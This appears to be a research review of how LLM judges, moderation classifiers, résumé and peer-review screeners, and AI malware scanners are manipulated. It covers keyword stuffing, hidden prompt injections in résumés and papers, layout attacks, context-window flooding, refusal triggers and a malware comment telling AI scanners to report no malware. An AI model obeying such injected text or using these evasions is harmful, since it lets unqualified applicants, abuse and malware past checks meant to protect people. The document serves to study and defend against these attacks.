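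The embedding methods got 67% of the stuffed Consumer Duty promotions right, the best result on that set, but this is weak evidence that they resist manipulation. Their scores barely varied from one promotion to another (MiniLM's ranged from 0.476 to 0.522 on a scale from 0 to 1), and their results on ordinary promotions are consistent with a tool that gives every text the same verdict. Added phrases can't change such a tool's verdict. If the methods behaved the same way on the stuffed set, they scored 67% only because that verdict was correct for 67% of the promotions.

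The cascade's failure matters more in practice. It got none of the stuffed fairness promotions right, although the LLM judge inside it scored 92% on them when used alone. On ordinary promotions, the keyword counter's score was usually uncertain, and the cascade referred 89% of them to the judge. Stuffing pushed the score out of the uncertain range, so the cascade accepted the counter's wrong answer and never sent the text to the judge, which would probably have corrected it. Any pipeline that sends only uncertain cases to its better model has this weakness if writers can make the first filter give wrong answers with high confidence.

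The judge's stated confidence was also unreliable, differing from its actual accuracy by 22 to 27 percentage points on average. Sarkar reduced the gap to between 4 and 10 points with an adjustment fitted to 20 ordinary promotions. There is no reason to expect that adjustment to work on stuffed promotions, which the judge usually got wrong.

### Does the fault lie in the model?

Since gpt-oss-120b had both written and judged the promotions, the stuffed texts themselves might have been at fault. To check this, Sarkar ran a second judge from a different model family, kimi-k2.6, and measured agreement between the two with Cohen's kappa:

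κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one passes a text. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two judges each pass half of all texts, chance alone produces 50% agreement, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. If each passes 90% of texts, chance produces 82% agreement, so the same 80% gives a kappa slightly below zero.

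On the fairness principle, kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.85 for ordinary promotions and 0.57 for stuffed ones. On the Consumer Duty, it fell from 0.49 to 0.16. Sarkar concludes that the weakness lies in the model, not the texts, because two judges gave materially different verdicts on the same texts.

The conclusion may be right, but kappa can't establish it, because kappa measures agreement, not accuracy. The reported percentages imply that gpt-oss-120b judged 4 of the 15 promotions stuffed for the Consumer Duty correctly, and 12 of the 13 stuffed for fairness. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 15 Consumer Duty promotions deserved to fail and gpt-oss-120b passed 11 of them. If the second judge passed only 3 of those 11 and failed everything else, it would be right about 12 promotions, and kappa would be 0.17. If it passed 13 promotions, including 10 of the same 11, it would be right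 about only 2, but kappa would be 0.19.

Low agreement would also be expected if the stuffing had made the promotions ambiguous, which is the explanation Sarkar wants to rule out. High agreement would not have settled the question either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer scoring instructions made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with people. The second judge's accuracy on the stuffed promotions would be much more informative than its agreement with the first.

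Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a stronger test on a related task, judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. They added a short fixed text before or after each reply, leaving the reply itself unchanged, and compared the verdicts with and without the addition. The test covered 600 replies, nine additions and eight AI judges. For most of the judges, they also measured how often verdicts varied on identical input. One addition overturned 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Another overturned 12.3% of the correct verdicts of Llama Guard 4, a model built for moderation. No addition changed the verdicts of another moderation model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, by more than its own random variation.

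These results support Sarkar's point that the same text can fool one judge but not another. But the weakness depended on the prompt as well as the model. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a stricter grading prompt, the 19.9% rate fell to 1.7%, so a better prompt might have protected Sarkar's judge too. On the two most vulnerable judges, additions that made a new claim overturned about three times as many verdicts as additions that only changed the tone, which fits Sarkar's explanation of why factual statements worked.

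Separately, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a much smaller model, trained to satisfy LLM judges, found patterns that misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. That kind of training requires a lot of feedback from a judge, so the result is only weak evidence of what an outsider could do in one attempt.

### How much weight 15 promotions can bear

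The standard 95% confidence interval for true accuracy is about 11% to 52% for four correct verdicts out of 15, and about 67% to 99% for 12 out of 13. The gap between the two principles is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the fall on the Consumer Duty is quite uncertain. Sarkar also compares averages for two sets of texts, which is a weaker design than comparing each text with its own altered version.

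Sarkar published the marking criteria before scoring anything, which prevents anyone from quietly adjusting them to suit the results. A bigger worry is that nobody else checked the labels, which matters most for the stuffed promotions. A compliance officer who reads that a customer can afford to lose everything can check the customer's records. An invented customer has no records, so a judge that treats the sentence as a fact about the scenario is making an arguable interpretation rather than a plain mistake. The stuffed set may also have contained good promotions with damaging phrases added, since the procedure called for phrases that suggested the opposite of the true verdict. Sarkar gives only one combined error rate, so it is unclear how many errors were wrongful passes.

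A regulator might also have divided the principles differently. FCA guidance on crypto promotions bases the fairness requirement partly on a rule in the Consumer Duty section of its handbook, and does not list the rule that Sarkar cites for that requirement.

Using one model as both author and judge could have inflated the scores on ordinary promotions, if the model was good at recognising the kind of bad advertisement it writes. The fall in scores would then look steeper than it should. But this would not explain why the judge's scores fell sharply on one principle and not the other, since the same model wrote the promotions for both.

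No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a regulator's labels or real promotions. The nearest work concerns search engines. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026) studies stuffing against LLMs that judge whether a document is relevant to a query, and calls it an underexplored weakness. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests LLMs that assess compliance with AI regulation, had already warned that developers could "game" such assessors through their technical documentation. For now, Principle-Bench is good evidence that stuffing can defeat a capable judge that does well on ordinary text, but it is a poor guide to how often that would happen.

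### Taking the rule away

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) changed the rule and kept each case the same. They took their cases from OmniCompliance-100K, a dataset that pairs rules with scenarios and uses labels drawn from enforcement texts. The cases covered 20 domains, including European data protection law, US health privacy law, money laundering and the policies of Reddit and GitHub, with up to 200 cases in each.

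Five models first judged each case with the correct rule. The researchers then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from an unrelated domain, or negated it by turning "must" into "must not". They did not negate rules that contained neither "must" nor "shall".

| Model | Verdicts changed, rule deleted | Verdicts changed, rule swapped | Verdicts changed, rule negated | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
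|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

The four general-purpose models were about 90% accurate, and two of them did slightly better without the rule. Reversing the rule's obligations changed at most about one verdict in seven. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter that the researchers adapted to a task it was never trained for, returned "compliant" almost every time.

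A model can only be right without the rule if the case itself reveals the answer. An earlier audit by the same team, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), shows how strongly these cases do so. The team measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen violation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen compliant case. Random guessing scores 0.5. A simple word-weight classifier that never read the rule scored 0.93, and a sentiment detector built from film reviews scored 0.91, because the violations in this dataset mostly sound bad. Word weights alone could largely solve four of the seven public compliance benchmarks that the team examined, including AIReg-Bench, whose labels come from human experts.

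Two features of the October experiment probably made the rule look less important than it is. The standard prompt cut every rule off after 300 characters, so the decisive clause may sometimes have been missing. It also required a one-word answer, so the models could not write out any reasoning first.

The August audit suggests that the second feature matters a good deal. In one of its tests, neither the rule nor the case alone reveals the answer. For example, one rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant accounts below $1,000 for retail customers and below $5,000 for institutions, and a second version swaps the limits. The account in question holds $2,500, so the answer depends on who owns it and which version applies. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.51 when limited to a single token and 0.85 when it could reason step by step, although the team ran the step-by-step version on only 40 of the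 200 sets of cases.

### When the rule does matter

Other researchers have found that judges depend on their rules more than the October figures suggest. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) removed the entire policy from three models that moderate conversations, and accuracy fell by 12 to 20 percentage points as the models began calling nearly everything safe. They then removed only the rule that each conversation broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons before answering switched in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply custom policies, switched in only 36%.

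Sadhu and colleagues found that changing the rule altered 8% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on their main dataset but 32% on a set of contract questions, where the model had to check a specific statement against an excerpt. The figure was 26% on a set of legal questions, but the model was only 50% accurate there, so some of those changes may be due to guessing. In exam marking, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that LLM judges' scores were inflated and diverged from one another without the marking scheme. Models seem to use the rule when they can't guess the answer from the text they are judging.

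The October study picked out cases that a model judged correctly with the rule and wrongly without it, between 94 and 187 for each general-purpose model. Replacing the rule with an irrelevant one changed 73% to 78% of these verdicts. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers had chosen cases where removing the rule changed the verdict, and an irrelevant rule is not very different from no rule.

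A correct citation also doesn't prove that a model has applied the rule. In the August audit, Li and colleagues' own moderation model correctly cited the broken clause 91% to 95% of the time. Yet when the team replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, the verdict changed in only 7% of cases. Asking models to quote the relevant clause before answering did not help in the October study either, and it lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by 2.8 points on the cases it was meant to improve.

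Judges can also be sensitive to how a rule is presented but not to its content. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that 65% to 79% of rules, depending on the model, got significantly different verdicts when they appeared alone than in a full set. Almost all the shifts were towards leniency in the full set. In a case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek model changed its verdict from safe to unsafe after the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found that judges' scores shifted when researchers renumbered the levels of a scoring scale but kept the descriptions the same. Outsiders can't exploit these details directly because operators control them, but the details can affect how leniently a judge treats a writer's text.

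### From ignoring the rule to gaming the tool

If a tool's verdict depends mostly on how a case sounds, whoever describes the case has a lot of influence over the verdict and may not even need to know the rule. For example, a seller could describe a late refund in a calmer, more official tone, and the tool might respond to that tone regardless of what the refund policy required.

The August audit contains one direct demonstration. The team built a probe, a small detector that reads a language model's internal numbers, and found that deleting the rule made no difference to its accuracy. They then added one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of each case. The probe reversed its verdict on 72% of the violations it had caught, while the word-weight classifier reversed only 3%. So at least one detector's accuracy did not depend on the rule, and surface wording easily changed its verdicts.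 The finding has limits, though. This probe reads the model's state at the last token, and adding a sentence at the beginning had almost no effect. In long texts, a sentence at the end moved the score about 22 times less.

*Verdict Without the Rule* contains no evidence of gaming, because none of its experiments altered a case. A model whose verdicts don't depend on the supplied rule may still resist manipulation well. It may have learned data protection law in training and apply it from memory. It could also reasonably treat "must not keep records secure" as a misprint. Llama Guard 3, the model least affected by the rule, would probably also be hard to manipulate by stuffing a case with trigger phrases, because it nearly always gives the same answer.

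No study has yet combined these two lines of research. An experiment that added trigger wording to the cases and also changed the rules, using the same judges, would show whether the judges that ignore the rules are also the easiest to fool. It would need cases that don't give away the answers, and judges with room to reason. Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest current models may be considerably better at following the rules and resisting manipulation.

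## Experiments on content moderation and on screening of applications and papers

Experiments on compliance judges are recent, but researchers have been rewriting abusive comments to get them past moderation software since at least 2017. The early experiments tested simpler tools than LLM judges, but they are still useful because they tried two tactics that platforms still face. One is to alter the offending words so the software no longer recognises them, and the other is to leave those words unchanged and add harmless ones.

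### Misspelled insults and the word "love"

Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scores comments for "toxicity", and publishers can use the scores to pick out comments for their moderators. In early 2017 a public website showed the score for anything a visitor typed. For *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine sample comments from the site and misspelled or broke up the insulting words. The scores, which had ranged from 79% to 91%, fell to between 2% and 20%, although a reader could still recognise the insults. The researchers could query the model but not see inside it. An edit that worked on a word in one comment was also likely to work on that word in another, so an attacker could test each word once and keep a list.

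Perspective also gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments. When Hosseini and colleagues negated the insults, so that a comment called people "not stupid", the scores stayed between 65% and 84%.

Edits that fool a model can later stop working. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tried the same nine edits the following year and got scores between 38% and 94%, which suggests that Google had updated the model. Only one still scored below 40%, the threshold under which Perspective rated a comment unlikely to be toxic. But when the researchers changed the spacing between words and added the word "love", all nine scored 37% or less.

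The title overstates the effect of adding "love". The team also tested seven research classifiers, using the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct (1 is perfect). Two of the classifiers read text character by character and scored 0.75 on unaltered posts. Changing the spaces between words lowered their scores to 0.54 and 0.56, and adding "love" as well lowered them only slightly more, to 0.52 and 0.55. The five classifiers that read whole words fell to about zero after the spacing change, with or without "love". For Perspective, the team reported only the combined effect of both changes.

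In another test, Gröndahl and colleagues left each hateful post intact and appended 10 to 50 common English words, much as spammers do in a good-word attack. The character-based classifiers' scores fell to 0.48 and 0.50, and one word-based classifier's score fell from 0.70 to 0.27. The researchers point out that adding abuse to a polite comment makes it abusive, but adding polite words to an abusive comment may not make it less abusive. A classifier that weighs all the words together misses this difference. Retraining on altered examples restored most of the lost accuracy for six of the seven classifiers.

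Later systems still have some of these weaknesses. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) found "troubling shortcomings" in an updated version of Perspective across several kinds of toxic language. The best recent evidence on misspelling is *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 moderation systems against three older automatic methods of altering characters and words. Between 5% and 63% of the altered messages got through, depending on the system.

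Those rates overstate how well the old methods work, because they include messages the system would have missed anyway. Perspective let through about 32% of the altered messages, but it also missed between 6% and 38% of the unaltered ones, depending on the category of harm. GPT-4o let through 8% to 10% of the altered messages and up to 11% of the unaltered ones. Misspelling therefore seems to have helped only a little against these systems.

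### Messages that people see and software misses

Yang and colleagues also developed a new attack that worked much better. The attacker has an ordinary user account and sees only whether a post passes, plus a score if the system gives one. The attack scatters a harmful message through a harmless text, such as a hotel review, and uses layout and visual emphasis to make the message stand out to a person. Most moderation systems receive only the sequence of characters, where praise for the hotel dilutes the harmful words.

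An attack like this is pointless if readers can't find the message, so the team first tested whether they could. In one round, 120 people compared 108 designs and said which made the message easier to recognise. In another, 250 people looked for messages in the best 21 designs and typed what they found, so the researchers could check their answers. The team kept the ten designs that at least 80% of participants could read, the best of which reached 92%.

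Participants knew they were looking for harmful content, so ordinary readers scrolling through a page would probably notice less. But participants weren't just guessing, since people shown only harmless text in control surveys reported harmful content about 3% of the time.

A single attempt using the most readable design reduced detection to zero in all five categories of harm for three of the ten systems in that test, including Llama Guard 3. Microsoft's Azure service held up best, but flagged only 12% to 17% of the messages, compared with 61% to 89% before. With up to three attempts, detection fell below 1% across the systems.

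Dilution alone accounts for much of this. On Perspective, mixing the message into harmless text got about 70% of messages through without visual emphasis and 99% with it. The readability results don't cover the version without emphasis, so it is unclear how many people would have understood those messages.

### Toxicity classifiers and differences between groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, gave their attacker full access to the model, which people outside a platform would not normally have. They trained four classifiers, two on comments written by people and two on machine-written statements about minority groups. They used each model's weights to find word substitutions that would reverse its classification.

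The paper reports that accuracy fell from 78–86% to nearly zero. The near-zero figure appears to cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded, so it was bound to be that low. The attack succeeded on 33% to 69% of texts, which is still a serious failure rate. The researchers present the substitutions as preserving meaning, but they don't report a test with human readers like the one in the layout study.

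They also report that vulnerability differs across demographic groups, based on how well a repair worked for each group. They switched off the two internal components of each classifier that the attack seemed to exploit most, then checked what share of the misjudged texts the classifier now got right. For one classifier, the repair fixed about 50% of the texts that mentioned Black people, 58% of those that mentioned White people and 90% of those that mentioned Hindus. For the machine-written statements, it fixed over 40% of those about Native Americans and as few as 10% of those about Chinese people.

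Some of these groups are very small (the Hindu group had fewer than 30 texts). The results are a good reason to check any repair separately for each group, since an average improvement could leave abuse of some groups poorly detected. But they don't show that abuse of one group is easier to disguise in the first place.

### Job applications

Job applicants can experiment much less than people posting comments, but some still try to manipulate the screening software. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés collected by the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden text intended to influence screening in about 1% of them. Over 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction. They were mostly keyword stuffing, with lists of skills and invented experience.

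The researchers measured how often applicants did this, but not whether it helped them. Drawing on the same hireEZ research, Barach (2026) suggests in *ResumeShield* that it might help because many systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and employers before scoring it. An invented job fits into one of those fields, while an instruction may not. Barach's own benchmark is weak evidence about real models because it replaces the LLM with a simple program written to obey certain instructions.

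Self-praise tests the effect of wording most directly, since it adds no qualifications. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. In the simplest test, all ten had equal experience, but one résumé contained an extra sentence that either called the candidate exceptionally well qualified or told the model to rank the candidate first.

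| Model | Extra sentence | Average places gained | Rounds in which the rank improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Self-praise | 4.2 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.1 | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Self-praise | 0.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 2.4 | 60% |

If ten equal candidates start in random order, their average place is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. DeepSeek therefore put the boastful candidate at or near the top almost every time. The model had to produce a strict ranking and had almost no other information to separate the candidates, so this result is less alarming than it sounds.

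In a harder test, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years. Self-praise raised a less experienced candidate by 3.0 places on average with DeepSeek and had no effect with GPT-4o-mini. The instruction had a much larger effect, raising the less experienced candidate by 6.5 places with DeepSeek and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. In a ranking of ten, a gain of 6.5 places must usually put a candidate ahead of several more experienced ones.

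The advantage shrinks as more applicants add the extra sentence. With DeepSeek and equally qualified candidates, the gain approached zero once about 80% of the résumés contained it.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested a wider range of tactics and models. They used real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements, and asked each model to label a candidate as a strong match, a potential match or no match. They then added one of four kinds of concealed text: keywords from the advertisement, invented work experience, an instruction, or a false notice that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. An attack succeeded if the candidate's label improved. These are some of the results:

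| Model | Keywords | Invented experience | Instruction | False requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.6% | 40.0% | 12.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 19.2% | 8.1% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 9.1% | 16.6% | 20.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 97.1% | 92.3% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.4% | 99.6% | 82.6% | 99.5% |

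Oddly, almost any addition improved the label GPT-5 gave when it used minimal reasoning. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's approach to safety training may be responsible, but GPT-5 mini resisted most attacks when it was allowed more reasoning, so training can't be the whole explanation. The models also ran at default settings, which leave some randomness in their answers, so a few of the improvements, especially among the low keyword rates, might have happened without any attack.

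The judgments were also unreliable. Three people with hiring experience labelled 61 of the pairings and agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. All three rejected the same 19 candidates, whom the models correctly rejected 95% of the time without an attack and 58% of the time with one, averaged over all attacks. This drop is the clearest sign that manipulation can promote plainly unqualified candidates, although it rests on only 19 cases.

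The job site Indeed has found hidden instructions in real résumés, always in very small white type. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (September 2025), Indeed researchers Akdemir and Levy tested ten instructions and emotional appeals on five OpenAI models, with 24 variations of prompt and output format. They counted an attack as successful if, across a set of résumés, it significantly reduced how often the model found no evidence that a résumé met a job criterion.

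By that measure, success ranged from 0.8% of tests for o4-mini to 52.1% for gpt-4.1-mini. These figures average over prompts with and without warnings about manipulation, so manipulation would usually succeed more often against a system without such warnings. A rate of 52.1% means that about half the combinations of text and prompt had a detectable effect, not that half the applicants got better results.

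None of these experiments used the flagship models of late 2026. The newest models they covered, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from 2025.

### Scientific papers

Some peer reviewers now pass the papers they review to an LLM, and *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) notes that they often do so illicitly. In 2025 the journal *Nature* reported that some submissions contained instructions for AI reviewers in white text on a white background, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). Some commentators justified this as self-defence against reviewers who use LLMs. The 2026 policy of ICLR, a major machine learning conference, classifies hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct.

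The experiments so far leave it unclear how much the hidden text helps. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) generated 1,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and found that very simple hidden instructions could raise the acceptance rate to 100%. But many of the models already accepted more than 95% of papers without such instructions, so for those models an attack could change fewer than five verdicts in 100.

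*Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a small test in which the researchers added an existing hidden prompt to two papers that ICLR had rejected, then asked GPT-4o to review each paper five times. The prompt's request for praise had no clear effect because the reviews were already very positive without the prompt. GPT-4o also ignored the prompt's request to leave out the paper's weaknesses.

In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a test of several AI review systems, rejected papers scored above the borderline for acceptance before anyone altered them, so starting from rejected papers doesn't necessarily leave more room for improvement. The researchers say the likely reasons are that authors often improve a rejected paper before posting it publicly and tend to post only the papers they consider strong.

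In the same test, the researchers put the hidden text in the conclusion, but one system usually cut papers off before that point. They therefore pasted the text directly into that system's input. This is a reasonable way to measure how the model responds, but a real author wouldn't have that access.

There is even less evidence about wording alone. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-written peer reviews, cites research that lists biases towards authority and long-winded text among the threats to AI review. Either bias would let authors gain an advantage without hiding anything, but the paper doesn't report how large the effects are.

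### How much the attacker needs feedback

These studies gave their attackers very different amounts of information about the target. Some of them allow a direct comparison:

| Test | What the attacker learned from the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues, Perspective | A score after every trial | All nine comments scored 20% or less |
| Gröndahl and colleagues, the same edits after an update | Nothing new | One of nine scored below 40% |
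| Furniturewala and Zubiaga, Llama Guard 2 | The model's weights | 80% of attacks succeeded |
| The same team, texts prepared on other classifiers | Nothing | 2% to 15% of texts changed the verdict |
| Yang and colleagues, first attempt | Nothing | 83% to 100% of messages passed |
| The same team, up to three attempts | Whether earlier attempts had passed | Over 99% of messages passed |

Attacks that depend on the details of one model seem to become much less effective without feedback from it. The substitutions that beat Llama Guard 2 were found using its own weights, while substitutions prepared on other classifiers rarely transferred. However, the overall transfer rate understates the risk somewhat, because 31% to 42% of the transferred attacks worked on toxic machine-written statements, the ones an evader cares about.

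The layout attack needed hardly any feedback. Yang and colleagues chose their designs for how well people could read them, so the first attempt was close to a true no-query attack, and it achieved most of the total success. Extra attempts helped mainly against the more resistant systems. Many moderation systems process characters and ignore how the text looks, so an attacker doesn't need to know which system a platform uses.

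The résumé experiments also used fixed text, but some researchers had advantages that an applicant lacks. Akdemir and Levy looked for the most effective instructions and found that repeating one three times worked better than including it once, which an applicant who submits only once can't discover. The two plain sentences that Baxi and colleagues tested are closer to what an uninformed applicant might write, but their effect depended heavily on the model.

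### Wording, lies and instructions

The experiments tested at least three kinds of manipulation that people often group together as prompt injection: favourable wording, false facts and direct instructions. Concealment is separate, because it changes what a person sees but often leaves the model's input unchanged.

In the tests by Mu and colleagues, instructions beat keywords in ten of twelve model configurations, and the gap was under 12 percentage points in all but one of them. Invented experience beat instructions in ten of the twelve. The false notice about job requirements often worked best, but it also told the model which label to give, so its success can't be attributed to the false facts alone.

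Self-praise had a less consistent effect. On DeepSeek, it worked as well as an instruction when the candidates were equal, but less well when they were not. It had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini. In content moderation, adding harmless text to harmful messages got most of them past Perspective without any instruction.

A filter that looks only for instructions would therefore miss most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés. It would also miss the same keywords if a candidate put them in plain view, where a recruiter may take them for an ordinary list of skills.

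## Attacks found in use: malware that addresses AI scanners

Malware authors can add text to a program without changing what the program does. Programming languages allow comments, which are notes for people reading the code, and the software that runs the program skips them. But a language model checking a file for malware often receives the whole file as text, including the comments, so a comment can affect the verdict without running. Adding one has almost no downside for the author, because people who run a program rarely see its comments.

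A model may also take a function's name as a clue to its purpose, as a person would, even though a function that adds two numbers will do so whatever it is called. Compiling code, or translating it into a form that the machine runs directly, removes comments but usually keeps quoted text, which security tools can extract. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes pipelines that send this text to a language model, which classifies the program or helps an analyst understand it. The study comes from Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco.

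Three claims about these samples are easy to confuse. The first, that a file contains text written for an AI, can be checked by anyone who has the file. The second, that the malware's author meant to mislead an AI, is an inference, though often a safe one. The third, that the text caused a product in use to give a wrong answer, needs evidence from the product itself. Security companies have published plenty of evidence for the first two claims but hardly any for the third.

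### Three methods in real samples

The simplest method is to say the file is harmless. FRUITSHELL is a short script that lets someone control another computer remotely. In a two-line comment at the top, its author told AI systems that the script only generated prime numbers and that they didn't need to analyse it. According to Fetterman, the script has no code for generating prime numbers.

Some malware authors add an order to the AI scanner, a technique called prompt injection. TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way* describes a sample, found by the security company Check Point, that contained an instruction to forget all earlier instructions and report that there was no malware. The FRUITSHELL comment relies more on a false statement, so it has as much in common with the invented work experience that some applicants hide in their résumés as with prompt injection.

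A malware author can use a refusal trigger, such as a request for weapons instructions inserted into the file, in the hope that the model will stop before it reports anything about the code. This doesn't depend on deceiving the model about the file, but it helps the author only if the pipeline lets files through without a verdict.

The third method fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. *GuardBreaker* (2026), an article from the Slovak security company ESET, mentions a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, whose main file repeated a stock phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. If the phrase is five tokens long, 40,000 copies will fill a 200,000-token window, and a pipeline that cuts off whatever doesn't fit will never show the model the script. A pipeline that splits long files and checks every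 piece would still reach it, but would cost more to run.

Repetition doesn't require the model to follow instructions or refuse anything. The author only has to guess how much text the pipeline will accept, and guessing too high just makes the file larger and odder.

ESET also suggests that attackers could next try tricks such as oddly structured files that a pipeline would read only in part, or malicious code presented as confidential information. They might also steer an AI agent towards actions that need human approval, and exploit the delay.

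### A comment copied word for word

The Talos study covers 84 distinct samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026. They belong to four families of related malware: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Talos found them with CAIRN, a toolkit for finding and tracking malware that involves AI (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). Among other things, CAIRN searches for natural-language text aimed at automated analysis.

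The samples vary a lot in sophistication. The Talos newsletter *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) contrasts simple comments with "template spraying", which is meant to trick specific language models. The name presumably refers to chat templates, the hidden markers that show a model where the operator's instructions end and the user's text begins. These markers differ between models, so an attacker who doesn't know which model will read a file could include several sets. MANTLEMAZE doesn't rely on the AI text alone, since it also exploits flawed drivers, the low-level programs that control hardware, to disable security software.

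The reuse of the FRUITSHELL comment is the most useful finding on the question of access. Someone submitted the original script to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many security products. Over the following 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four distinct actors. None was a version of FRUITSHELL, so the comment hadn't come along with the rest of the code. At least one actor had considerable skill, judging by a collection of scripts that Talos calls ROZESHELL and describes as advanced.

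This is good evidence that people attempt manipulation without access to the model. The people who copied the comment needed only a file in which somebody else had already used it. They put it unchanged into different programs and used it against whatever defences their victims had. If it had been tuned to one product, they would have had little reason to expect it to work on others.

Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, who are paid to break into organisations' systems and report weaknesses, so its original author may have had a legitimate purpose. However, Fetterman cites a report from Google's threat intelligence group that FRUITSHELL was in active use in the wild. Either way, it is hard to dispute that the comment was meant to influence an AI, because it mentions AI and makes a false statement about the script.

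Copying is much weaker evidence that the comment works. Some of the copiers may have tested it on a rented model first, but they could also have reasoned that adding two lines was effortless and might help. The theory of strategic classification predicts that a trick this easy can spread even if it seldom works.

However, a comment addressed to AI systems makes a file that would have passed unnoticed easier to find. If the comment is copied word for word, one search finds every copy. Fetterman argues that the text must always be plaintext and is therefore always detectable. That holds for the FRUITSHELL comment, but a script discovered later in October 2026 suggests this is too strong as a general rule.

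### What the 35% figure means

Talos also tested these techniques and found that the best ones steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Cadieux's summary applies that figure to the techniques in general, but Fetterman's narrower wording should take priority because it comes from the study itself.

The 35% rate was measured in test runs, not in attacks on companies. It would worry anyone who relied on a language model alone, but there are reasons to expect very different rates elsewhere. Akdemir and Levy's résumé attacks succeeded far more often on some models than on others, and a stricter grading prompt removed most of the effect that Zhou and colleagues had measured on GPT-4o-mini. A security company that writes its prompts with hostile files in mind could plausibly see a similar improvement.

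As with the misspelled messages in the moderation tests, some files might have passed without the added text. If a model missed 10% of malicious files anyway, the text would account for only 25 of the 35 percentage points.

Repeated attempts may help an attacker less than the 35% rate suggests, because copies of the same comment will often succeed or fail together on the same model. If five attempts were independent, at least one version of a program would get through about 88% of the time, but the real figure could be far closer to 35%.

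According to TechRadar, Check Point ran the code with the "no malware" instruction through an AI analysis system, which still detected the malicious program. This was one sample on one system, so the result doesn't conflict with the Talos figure, but it is one of the few cases in which anyone has published both a real sample and a model's response to it.

### The Hades packages

In June 2026 attackers used a refusal trigger in a much larger operation. Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made packages from public libraries such as npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI. An attacker who gets malicious code into a popular package can reach everyone who installs it. *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, a report from the security company Socket, describes one wave of such attacks.

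Some of the packages were genuine research tools, such as software for analysing patients' symptoms, to which the attackers had added malicious code. Others had names one letter different from those of popular packages, so a programmer might install them by mistyping. The malware searched programmers' computers and automated build systems for passwords and access keys. The attackers could then use stolen keys to publish more malicious packages and spread the campaign.

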